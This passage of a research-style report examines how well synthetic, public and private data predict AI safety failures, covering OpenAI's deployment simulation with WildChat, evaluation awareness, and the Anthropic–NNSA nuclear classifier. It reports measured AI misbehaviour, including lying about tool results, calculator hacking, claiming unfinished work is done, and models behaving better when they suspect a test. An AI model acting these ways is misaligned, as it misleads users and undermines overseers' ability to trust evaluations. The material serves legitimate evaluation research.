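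Difficulty also affects rankings if it leaves models' scores too close together. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking, but scores already close to 100% have little room to rise. Suppose two models score 70% and 90% on a private set, and 97% and 99% on an easier synthetic one. If we treat the scores as independent, an evaluator needs about 80 questions per model to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference on the private set, and about 1,000 on the synthetic one.

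Newer models have not solved this problem. *EvalBuilder* (October 2026) had frontier models build cheaper replacements for costly evaluations. Six of the ten benchmarks shrank the differences between models' scores, while others exaggerated them and still ranked the models incorrectly. The benchmarks were least reliable on models held out during benchmark construction.

### Do models do better on tests they wrote?

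A test set written by a language model can change the rankings in that model's favour. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Models gained an advantage from writing the texts and from grading the translations, and a larger one from doing both. The bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first, even when the other models agreed on a different order. Telling the models to write varied texts didn't prevent this, because each kept its own style, but choosing more diverse texts reduced the bias somewhat.

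*Silencer* (2025) also finds this self-bias in benchmarks written by language models and traces it to several causes, so removing one may not be enough. It reports that some models score lower than they should on generated benchmarks in general.

Other results are more mixed. On CondaQA, the scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini rose the most, and both models come from the same company as GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions. But GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points, and on DROP, Llama gained the most. Bommarito had four language models classify SHELF texts and found that they were not consistently better on texts from their own model family. Recognising a text's subject may depend less on style than translating or answering a question does.

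An evaluator can measure self-bias by having several models write test sets and running every model on every set. *BenchBench* (2026) publishes tables of such scores. If a model does unusually well on its own set, the evaluator can leave that score out.

Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, used this idea to find out which of six language models wrote the best training data. They trained a small classifier on each model's data and tested it only on sets that the other five models had written. The method picked the best model, as judged by human test data, in 20 of 33 cases. Always picking the largest model would have been right in 12 cases, and picking at random in 5. When the method was wrong, its pick was usually nearly as good as the best model, and the average loss over all cases was less than one point.

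For a safety test, self-bias would matter most if a developer used its own model to write a public stand-in and then reported that the model was safer than its competitors. The simplest precaution is to generate the test with models from several companies, preferably companies whose models the test won't compare.

Machine-written text can also change how accurate the grader is. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four language models grade 224 answers by real students to maths problems and 224 answers by language models to the same problems. All four graded the machine-written answers more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two points on 29% of the students' answers and 13% of the machine-written ones. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the students' answers, never differed from the first by two points or more.

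A grader that works well on tidy synthetic conversations may misgrade real ones. In most safety tests its input is mainly a model's responses, which are machine-written with either set of prompts, but it also has to interpret the user's messages. An evaluator should therefore have people check its grades on both sets.

### A human-written copy of TruthfulQA

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know how much contamination had raised scores on TruthfulQA. The best evidence would have been a private portion of the test, held back when the rest became public, but none existed. They wrote a new test set to serve as that portion and called it a retro-holdout.

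TruthfulQA's makers had selected some questions because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version was no longer available, so nobody could repeat the selection, and the researchers imitated only questions about common misconceptions that had not been selected this way. People wrote all the new questions, usually modelling each one on a randomly chosen original.

The researchers then looked for differences between the two sets in four ways:

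- *Difficulty.* Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out took both sets. Their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points.
- *Classification.* A language model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.
- *Embeddings.* A permutation test compared how similar in meaning the questions within each set were to one another.
- *Human judgement.* People saw two original questions and a new one, and picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

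None of the tests found a significant difference at the 5% level, so Haimes and colleagues treated the sets as interchangeable. They then ran twenty newer models on both, and some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the open model Mistral 7B. The researchers concluded that these gaps must come from the models' exposure to the public test, either directly or through developers' efforts to score well on it.

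This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. For Davinci-002, an older model, the difference in difficulty was −3.3 points, plus or minus 8.0. The true difference could be from about −11 to +5 points, and 11 points is as large as GPT-4's gap. The researchers don't explain what the "plus or minus" covers. If it is one standard error, a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, and a difference in difficulty could account for even the 16-point gap.

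The estimate for another older model, GPT-NeoX 20B, was more precise, at −1.3 ± 2.8 points. But all three models were weak by the standards of 2024, and the researchers had to give them extra help, such as worked examples. Two sets can be equally hard for one model but not for another, as with the cipher puzzles in NOLLI, so these results are little evidence about stronger models. Ruling out a difference that matters would also have required a much larger comparison. By the formula for equivalence tests, showing that two sets differ by less than 5 points takes about 2,200 questions in each, if models answer half of them correctly.

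The procedure also made the tests easier to pass. The researchers expected to revise a retro-holdout several times, and built tools to show which words or topics distinguished the new questions from the originals. This is a sensible way to improve a copy, but if a team keeps revising a set until it passes, the result is weaker evidence of a match than it would be for a set written once.

Contamination is still a likely explanation for part of the gap. In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers to each TruthfulQA question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing text exactly in 12% of cases, ChatGPT in 10% and Mistral 7B in 15%, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. Mistral 7B had the most exact matches but the smallest gap of the three, though three models are too few to reveal a pattern. The retro-holdout doesn't show how much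 of the gap came from contamination.

The same uncertainty affects GSM1k, a set of school maths problems that other researchers wrote to match the public test GSM8k. They found that some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the version that Haimes and colleagues cite and up to 8 in Bommarito's later summary. Haimes and colleagues could tell GSM1k apart from GSM8k using their own tests, so some of the drop may reflect a difference between the problems.

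Later work has mostly turned to machine-written copies and to rankings, and has not settled how large a difference in difficulty is acceptable. Bommarito fixed a rule for SHELF in advance, but it covered rank correlations and set no margin for scores. *EvalBuilder* recommends holding back some models and fresh responses to check the finished benchmark, which addresses the problem of revising a test set until it passes.

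The owner of a private test set can avoid the main weakness of the TruthfulQA study by running current models on both sets before publishing the synthetic one. No model can have trained on the synthetic questions yet, so if the private set hasn't leaked either, any gap beyond chance comes from differences between the questions. If newer models show a larger gap after publication, contamination becomes a more plausible explanation.

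## Can public conversations predict how a model behaves with private users?

A public collection of real conversations can show roughly how often a model will misbehave with private users, but the predictions are often wrong by a factor of two or three. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 compared how often its models failed on WildChat, a public data set, with how often they failed with its own users.

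WildChat contains a million conversations that real people had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access and agreed that researchers could publish the anonymised text. Because these conversations aren't synthetic, OpenAI's results don't directly show how well synthetic ones would predict failures, but they do provide a baseline for comparison. WildChat is free, so synthetic conversations are hardly worth making for this purpose unless they predict failures better.

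### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's method is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
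2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, grade each reply for every known kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the predicted failure rate.
5. If the company releases the new model, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

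Suppose a user asked a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take, got an answer, and then mentioned having kidney disease. The simulation keeps the old model's answer, has the new model reply to the message about kidney disease, and then stops. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

The researchers mostly measure error as a ratio. If the predicted rate is $\hat r$ and the actual rate is $r$, the error is

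$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right).$$

The error is the ratio between the predicted and actual failure rates, with the larger divided by the smaller, so a perfect prediction has an error of 1. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, predictions of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. A ratio suits failures this rare better than a difference in percentage points.

### How well do private conversations predict failures?

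Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as producing hateful content or lying about the result of a web search. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5.

When a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For nine of the 20 kinds of failure, OpenAI also had its usual safety test, made of difficult user prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. Of the 13 changes of that size for these nine, the simulation predicted 12 directions correctly and the usual test predicted 7.

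The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that every failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The researchers had publicly registered that they expected the simulation to beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. They fixed their final predictions before seeing the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but not on average. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

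| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation's predictions were more accurate than assuming no change in the first three rows and less accurate in the last three. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior was about 21 times as common as predicted.

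The average depends heavily on a few common failures. For example, a copying error initially put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better than the simple forecast on average, though not significantly. The researchers found the error after seeing the outcomes and report only the corrected result, which is less favourable to the simulation.

They point out that many failures were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation did better than that forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defence, since a large increase in failures is what a company most needs to know about before a release. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so an evaluator can't trust the simulation only in those cases.

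The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three models. Most of this correlation probably arises because the relative frequency of different failures changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

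### Old prompts and an unfaithful test environment

A simulation can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the company collected the prefixes, or because the model runs in a different environment during the test, for instance with different software or web search results.

Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after its release. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its failure rate in the simulation with GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ its rate in the simulation with its own, and $r$ its actual rate. Then

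$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the error from old prompts, because both simulations use the same environment. The second is the error from the environment, because the conversations come from the same period. These errors can partly or fully cancel. If old prompts double the apparent rate of a failure and the environment halves it, the prediction will be right by luck.

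The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly blame the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

This matters when replacing a private test set, because better prompts reduce only the first kind of error. If an evaluator runs a private set and a synthetic one in the same unrealistic environment, their failure rates may agree closely but both be far from the rate among users, and an equivalence test on the two sets can't detect that gap.

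The age of public conversations may affect how well they predict a model's behavior. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to its instructions for the models, but the researchers still suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations. WildChat's conversations are two to three years older than the ones they were used to predict.

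### What happened with WildChat

OpenAI researchers tested WildChat by using its conversations as prefixes and comparing the resulting predictions with actual failure rates in ChatGPT. They published two sets of results, which differ because they cover different models.

In the July paper by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often. That is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but more than a third of the predictions were wrong.

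An error of a factor of 2.44 is too large for most decisions about a safety limit. Suppose a company allows failures in up to 5% of replies and WildChat predicts 3%. If that prediction were off by the average factor, the actual rate would be either 1.2% or 7.3%. Using private conversations would narrow this only to 1.7% or 5.3%, so the model could still be over the limit.

Chance explains some of the error, because most of the failures OpenAI tracked occur in fewer than one in 1,000 replies. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will contain five cases on average. But about a quarter of such samples will contain at most two or at least eight, so the estimated rate will be off by a factor of 1.6 or more even if the prompts are perfectly representative.

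The June post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added GPT-5 and the older model o3, for a total of five models, and tracked 19 kinds of failure. Of the predictions based on WildChat, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. Since the actual rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. But a company with a 5% limit would have to require a predicted rate below about 0.5% to allow for an elevenfold error.

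Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each kind of failure, once by their WildChat results and once by their actual rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Swapping the first and third of five models gives a correlation of 0.6 and puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order. WildChat therefore helps somewhat in choosing between models, but a company that cares about one particular failure would often choose the wrong model.

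WildChat is probably better suited to finding failures than to the other four uses of a test set. GPT-5.1 was the first model known to do calculator hacking, and it did so on WildChat about as often as with real users. People wrote the WildChat messages before GPT-5.1 existed, but old conversations can still reveal a new failure because the new model writes the reply.

Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which some graders need to judge whether the model lied on purpose. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar failures from 2.5 to 3.1 in the July paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the June post. The increase in the paper wasn't statistically significant. In the post, the error roughly tripled for one failure, presenting uncertain information as certain.

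### Why WildChat does worse for agents

WildChat was least accurate for failures connected to agents, meaning models that use tools or carry out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six kinds of failure in this group, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large for this group as for the others.

A few enormous errors probably account for the 37-fold figure, which can't describe typical errors. Six of the eight failures behind the average error of 3.6 are agentic, so that average would be much higher if agentic errors were typically 37 times the others. The agentic predictions were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance in small counts, so the conclusion that WildChat does worse on this group is sound, though the size of the gap is unclear.

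This is probably because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The comparison may understate the problem, since most ChatGPT traffic is also ordinary conversation, whereas a single task in a product for programmers can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Simulating tasks in which a model uses tools is harder because they depend on files and websites that change, and because it would be dangerous to let an untested model act on real systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model make up the result of each tool call. They then showed another model a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,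 when the simulator could also see the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

All of these aids came from OpenAI's private records of its employees' work. OpenAI now uses such simulations when it releases a model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. An outsider would need similar public records to repeat this, and WildChat has none.

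### Can models tell a test from real use?

Real conversations, public or private, have an advantage as test data because they don't look like a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a threat to any test set because a model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations built from private prefixes and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests. Many of the errors on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

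The traditional tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. GPT-5.2 mostly recognised them by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. One of them, SWE-Bench, consists of real problems from software projects, so real material alone doesn't make a test look real. None of the tests was a synthetic copy of ordinary user conversations, which might be harder to recognise. The near-100% figure therefore shows how easily a model can recognise some tests, but an evaluator would have to measure the rate for a particular synthetic set.

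An evaluator could show the model private and synthetic transcripts and compare how often it flags each kind as synthetic. Statistical agencies use a classifier in a similar way to tell synthetic records from real ones, but here the model being tested is the classifier. If it flags 5% of the private transcripts and 60% of the synthetic ones, it can detect a difference that could affect its behaviour, even if human readers see none.

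A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the test. The researchers found that in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Metagaming, which is any reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the model, occurred in 62% to 76% of samples from those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

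### Does recognising a test change the result?

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives some evidence from another company's model. In a set of alignment tests, a classifier flagged 10.9% of samples for reasoning by Muse Spark that it might be in a test. The rate averaged 17.6% on public tests and 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones.

Meta suggests two explanations. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may be more realistic. If the first is right, publishing a synthetic test set could make later models more likely to recognize it as a test, even if no developer deliberately trains on the questions. If the second is right, a realistic set could remain useful after publication. Meta's comparison can't separate the two explanations because the public and internal tests also cover different topics.

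Meta then compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't. The scores differed significantly in three of the ten tests analysed. In its summary, Meta reports three of 20, counting tests on which the model showed no awareness.

- On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines questions it can't answer, it correctly declined 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% otherwise.
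- On questions about images that were missing, it invented an answer 14% of the time when suspicious and 32% otherwise.
- On IHEval, a test of whether it gives priority to the right instructions, it scored 0.87 when suspicious and 0.82 otherwise.

In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test. The effect on the overall scores was small because suspicion was uncommon. On AbstentionBench, the model suspected a test in 8.5% of samples, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference in performance, it raised the overall score by only about two percentage points. The same effect would raise the score by about 25 points in a model that suspected a test every time.

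Meta acknowledges that suspicion may not have caused the difference. An obvious trick question could make the model suspicious and also be easier to decline. Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. A test that models recognise would therefore tend to overstate their safety.

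The problem has grown with newer models. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. In September, the news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and that Apollo thought this made its own tests less useful. OpenAI's system card for the model also warns readers to consider evaluation awareness when its tests find no failures.

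A synthetic set could therefore stop matching a private one even if nobody changes or trains on either. Suppose today's models don't recognise the synthetic prompts as a test, and fail 5% of the time on both sets. If next year's model does recognise them, its failure rate might fall to 2% on the synthetic set but stay at 5% with real users, so the evaluator would see an improvement that users don't get.

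Models should be less likely to recognise WildChat prompts as a test because the prompts come from real users. But the published comparison of awareness used private prefixes, so it doesn't show how often models recognise WildChat. WildChat has also been public since 2024, and OpenAI's results don't show how accurate predictions from WildChat would remain if developers trained on it.

### How WildChat compares with synthetic audits

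Dangerous situations are rare in real conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI says that in its experiments, the simulation couldn't measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, even with private data. Synthetic tests can avoid this problem by creating the rare situations on purpose.

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates long conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared its results with WildChat's for models from several companies. They had 15 models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each reply was misaligned. They took the Petri scores from a chart that Jan Leike of Anthropic published in January 2026, which included 11 of the 15 models.

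The two rankings were almost identical. They had a rank correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, since one method uses mostly short, everyday conversations and the other uses elaborate invented ones.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high, in which case everyday conversations would predict serious risks well. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests. Both methods would then measure how well a model avoids these faults, and neither ranking would be much help in predicting rare, serious failures.

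Ranking the models on Petri's most serious failures alone could decide between these explanations. If WildChat still gave nearly the same order, the first explanation would become more likely. If the agreement disappeared, the overall scores must have hidden the difference.

The models' ages may also explain part of the agreement. Newer models scored better on both methods and, as with the machine-written benchmarks, rankings are easier to reproduce when the models differ greatly. Some points on the Anthropic chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to identify the models.

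Another concern was that an OpenAI model might judge other OpenAI models leniently. Using o3 as the judge instead gave nearly the same ranking of all 15 models, with a correlation of 0.971. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a bias that the two judges share.

The 0.973 figure measures agreement between a public test and a synthetic one. Neither ranking was checked against private conversations from the other companies. Where Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat against actual failure rates, the average rank correlation was only 0.57. That figure covers five models from one company and one kind of failure at a time, which makes agreement harder to achieve, but it is more relevant to what happens to users.

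### OpenAI checked its own predictions

Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons, because only OpenAI has the private conversations. Its staff chose the sample, wrote the grading instructions and calculated the actual failure rates, using another OpenAI model as the grader. The registered predictions and the unfavourable result for GPT-5.4 do make the work more credible.

The "actual" rates also leave out many users. The ChatGPT sample includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excludes temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. People may well use temporary chats for the sensitive questions that matter most in a safety test, such as those about an overdose.

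The same grader labelled the predicted and the actual replies. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors that affect both sets. If the grader misses half of the dangerous medical answers in both WildChat and private conversations, the prediction can look perfect even though both rates are half of what they should be.

It is also unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models. Its conversations come from people who chose to use ChatGPT, so Williams and colleagues say it may represent OpenAI's users better than other companies' users. They encourage other developers to run the same comparison. Until one does, or lets outsiders test on its private data, an auditor who uses WildChat to estimate another company's failure rate will have no measurement of how accurate that estimate is.

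## What happened when synthetic prompts replaced classified and user data?

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which monitors the country's nuclear stockpile, used synthetic prompts to test a safety tool because neither could share its real data with the other. The tool did well on the prompts, but on real conversations it made a kind of mistake that the test hadn't revealed.

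The tool is a classifier that labels conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as concerning or benign. The test measured the classifier's mistakes, which could be missing a harmful conversation or flagging a harmless one (a false positive).

### How the two sides tested the classifier

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which means that they tried to make it give out dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of such tests, the two sides started on the classifier. Anthropic describes a cycle of five steps:

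1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate talk about developing nuclear weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
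4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised its approach, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

One strength of this design is that an NNSA specialist can use classified knowledge to judge a prompt and share only the verdict. But the specialists could check only the prompts they were given. If NNSA left a warning sign off the list because it was too sensitive, Anthropic couldn't deliberately build it into the classifier or write prompts to test for it, so the classifier could have missed that sign and still scored perfectly.

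Repeating the cycle makes the final score less convincing, as with the revised copy of TruthfulQA, because each revision can fit the classifier more closely to the test prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Testing the final classifier on new prompts would have avoided this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

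### What the published figures imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but these figures are enough to work out the proportions. Let $h$ be the share of harmful prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so

$$1 - 0.962 = h\,(1 - 0.948), \qquad h = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73.$$

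About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. If half had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored 97.4% instead of 96.2%.

Anthropic developed more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published results cover slightly more than 300 prompts, about 230 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 12 of the harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would then be about 91% to 97%.

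The result of no false positives is less precise than it looks. If the classifier's true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent benign prompts is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{80} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/80} \approx 0.037.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3.7%. This limit is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. The true rate may be much lower, but 80 prompts are too few to show that. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

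The limit is higher if the prompts are similar. If the 80 benign prompts were 20 questions, each worded four ways, and the classifier always classified all four versions the same way, the limit would be about 14%.

### When almost every conversation is harmless

A few percentage points of uncertainty in the false positive rate matter a lot when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose users have one million conversations about nuclear topics and 100 of them are harmful. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of those. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false positive rates, all of which are compatible with no mistakes on 80 prompts.

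| True false positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of all conversations that are harmful (the base rate) and $s$ is the detection rate, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful is

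$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With a false positive rate of 3.7%, nearly 99% of flagged prompts would be harmful in a test where 73% of all prompts are harmful, but only about one in 390 flagged conversations would be harmful in the hypothetical traffic. The classifier would still label about 96% of the million conversations correctly, almost the same accuracy as in the published test, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate because so few of the conversations are harmful.

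To show that at least half of the flagged conversations would be harmful, Anthropic would have needed to test more than 30,000 benign prompts without wrongly flagging any. A language model can write that many, but they would also have to be as varied as real conversations.

A case from biology suggests that real misuse can be rare. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations that contractors had with its models to help improve them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message the contractors had sent. Out of about 133 million exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the rest came from deliberate red teaming, which left 62, or about 5%, from other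 sources. A transcript can contain many exchanges, so these numbers don't give a rate, and contractors may behave differently from ordinary users.

### What happened on live traffic

Anthropic experimentally deployed the nuclear classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It soon flagged harmless conversations. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier mislabeled some conversations about the news as attempts at misuse.

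A larger synthetic set would not necessarily have revealed this problem. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of conversations about nuclear news and no other harmless conversations. A synthetic set without news questions will show no false positives, whether it has 80 prompts or 80,000. If news makes up 1% of harmless nuclear conversations in a quiet month, the false positive rate is 0.1%. If a crisis raises that share to 20%, the same classifier's false positive rate rises to 2%.

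Anthropic corrected the mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the wrongly flagged conversations were about current events. Such a step can remove most false alarms. In a hypothetical case where the classifier flags 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 harmful ones, and the second step clears 99% of the harmless ones and 5% of the harmful ones, about 100 harmless and 90 harmful conversations remain. Anthropic hasn't published the step's error rates. Single synthetic prompts couldn't have tested it because it depends on what many people are talking about at the same time.

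The company argues that deployment confirmed the classifier's value. It says the classifier still performed well even though real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data. In its main example, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of the company's own red teamers, who didn't know about the classifier. This shows that the classifier was running and could recognise concerning prompts from people who weren't trying to test it. But those prompts were probably more like the synthetic ones than like messages from someone hiding their purpose.

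### Which claims needed real traffic?

The synthetic test supports the claim that the classifier can separate clear weapons questions from clearly harmless ones. Synthetic prompts suited this purpose better than a random sample of user conversations would have, because in the hypothetical traffic above, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of containing any harmful ones.

Anthropic also took the absence of false positives as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Testing that claim requires real traffic, because it depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. The test is fairly easy, since reviewers only have to read the flagged conversations. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the classifier checked, how many it flagged and how many of those were harmful without revealing anyone's messages, but its announcement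 includes none of these figures.

Real traffic is much less useful for measuring the detection rate. If the classifier misses 5 harmful conversations among a million, reviewers would have to read about 45% of the unflagged ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 94.8% detection rate from the synthetic test is therefore hard to replace, but it applies only to the kinds of prompts in that test. A real attacker might split a project into innocent-looking questions across several conversations.

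The detection rate also applies only to conversations that the classifier processes. If it processed a random 10% of traffic and detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations in that sample, it would catch about 9 or 10 of the 100 harmful conversations.

### Was the classifier needed at all?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

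Her argument also applies to NNSA's red teaming. If its staff failed to get secrets out of Claude, the reason might be that Claude had none, in which case the failure would not be evidence that Claude's safeguards work. The classifier's accuracy doesn't resolve this objection either, because it measures whether the tool recognises dangerous questions, not how much Claude's answers would help.

But a model may be dangerous without any secrets in its training data. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, held with nuclear experts, warns that AI could combine public information to find weaknesses in nuclear facilities. This only partly answers Khlaaf, since it concerns sabotage and theft rather than weapon design. The document also says an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. A classifier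 could still help identify people trying to build a weapon, even if Claude can't help them.

### Later reports on the classifier

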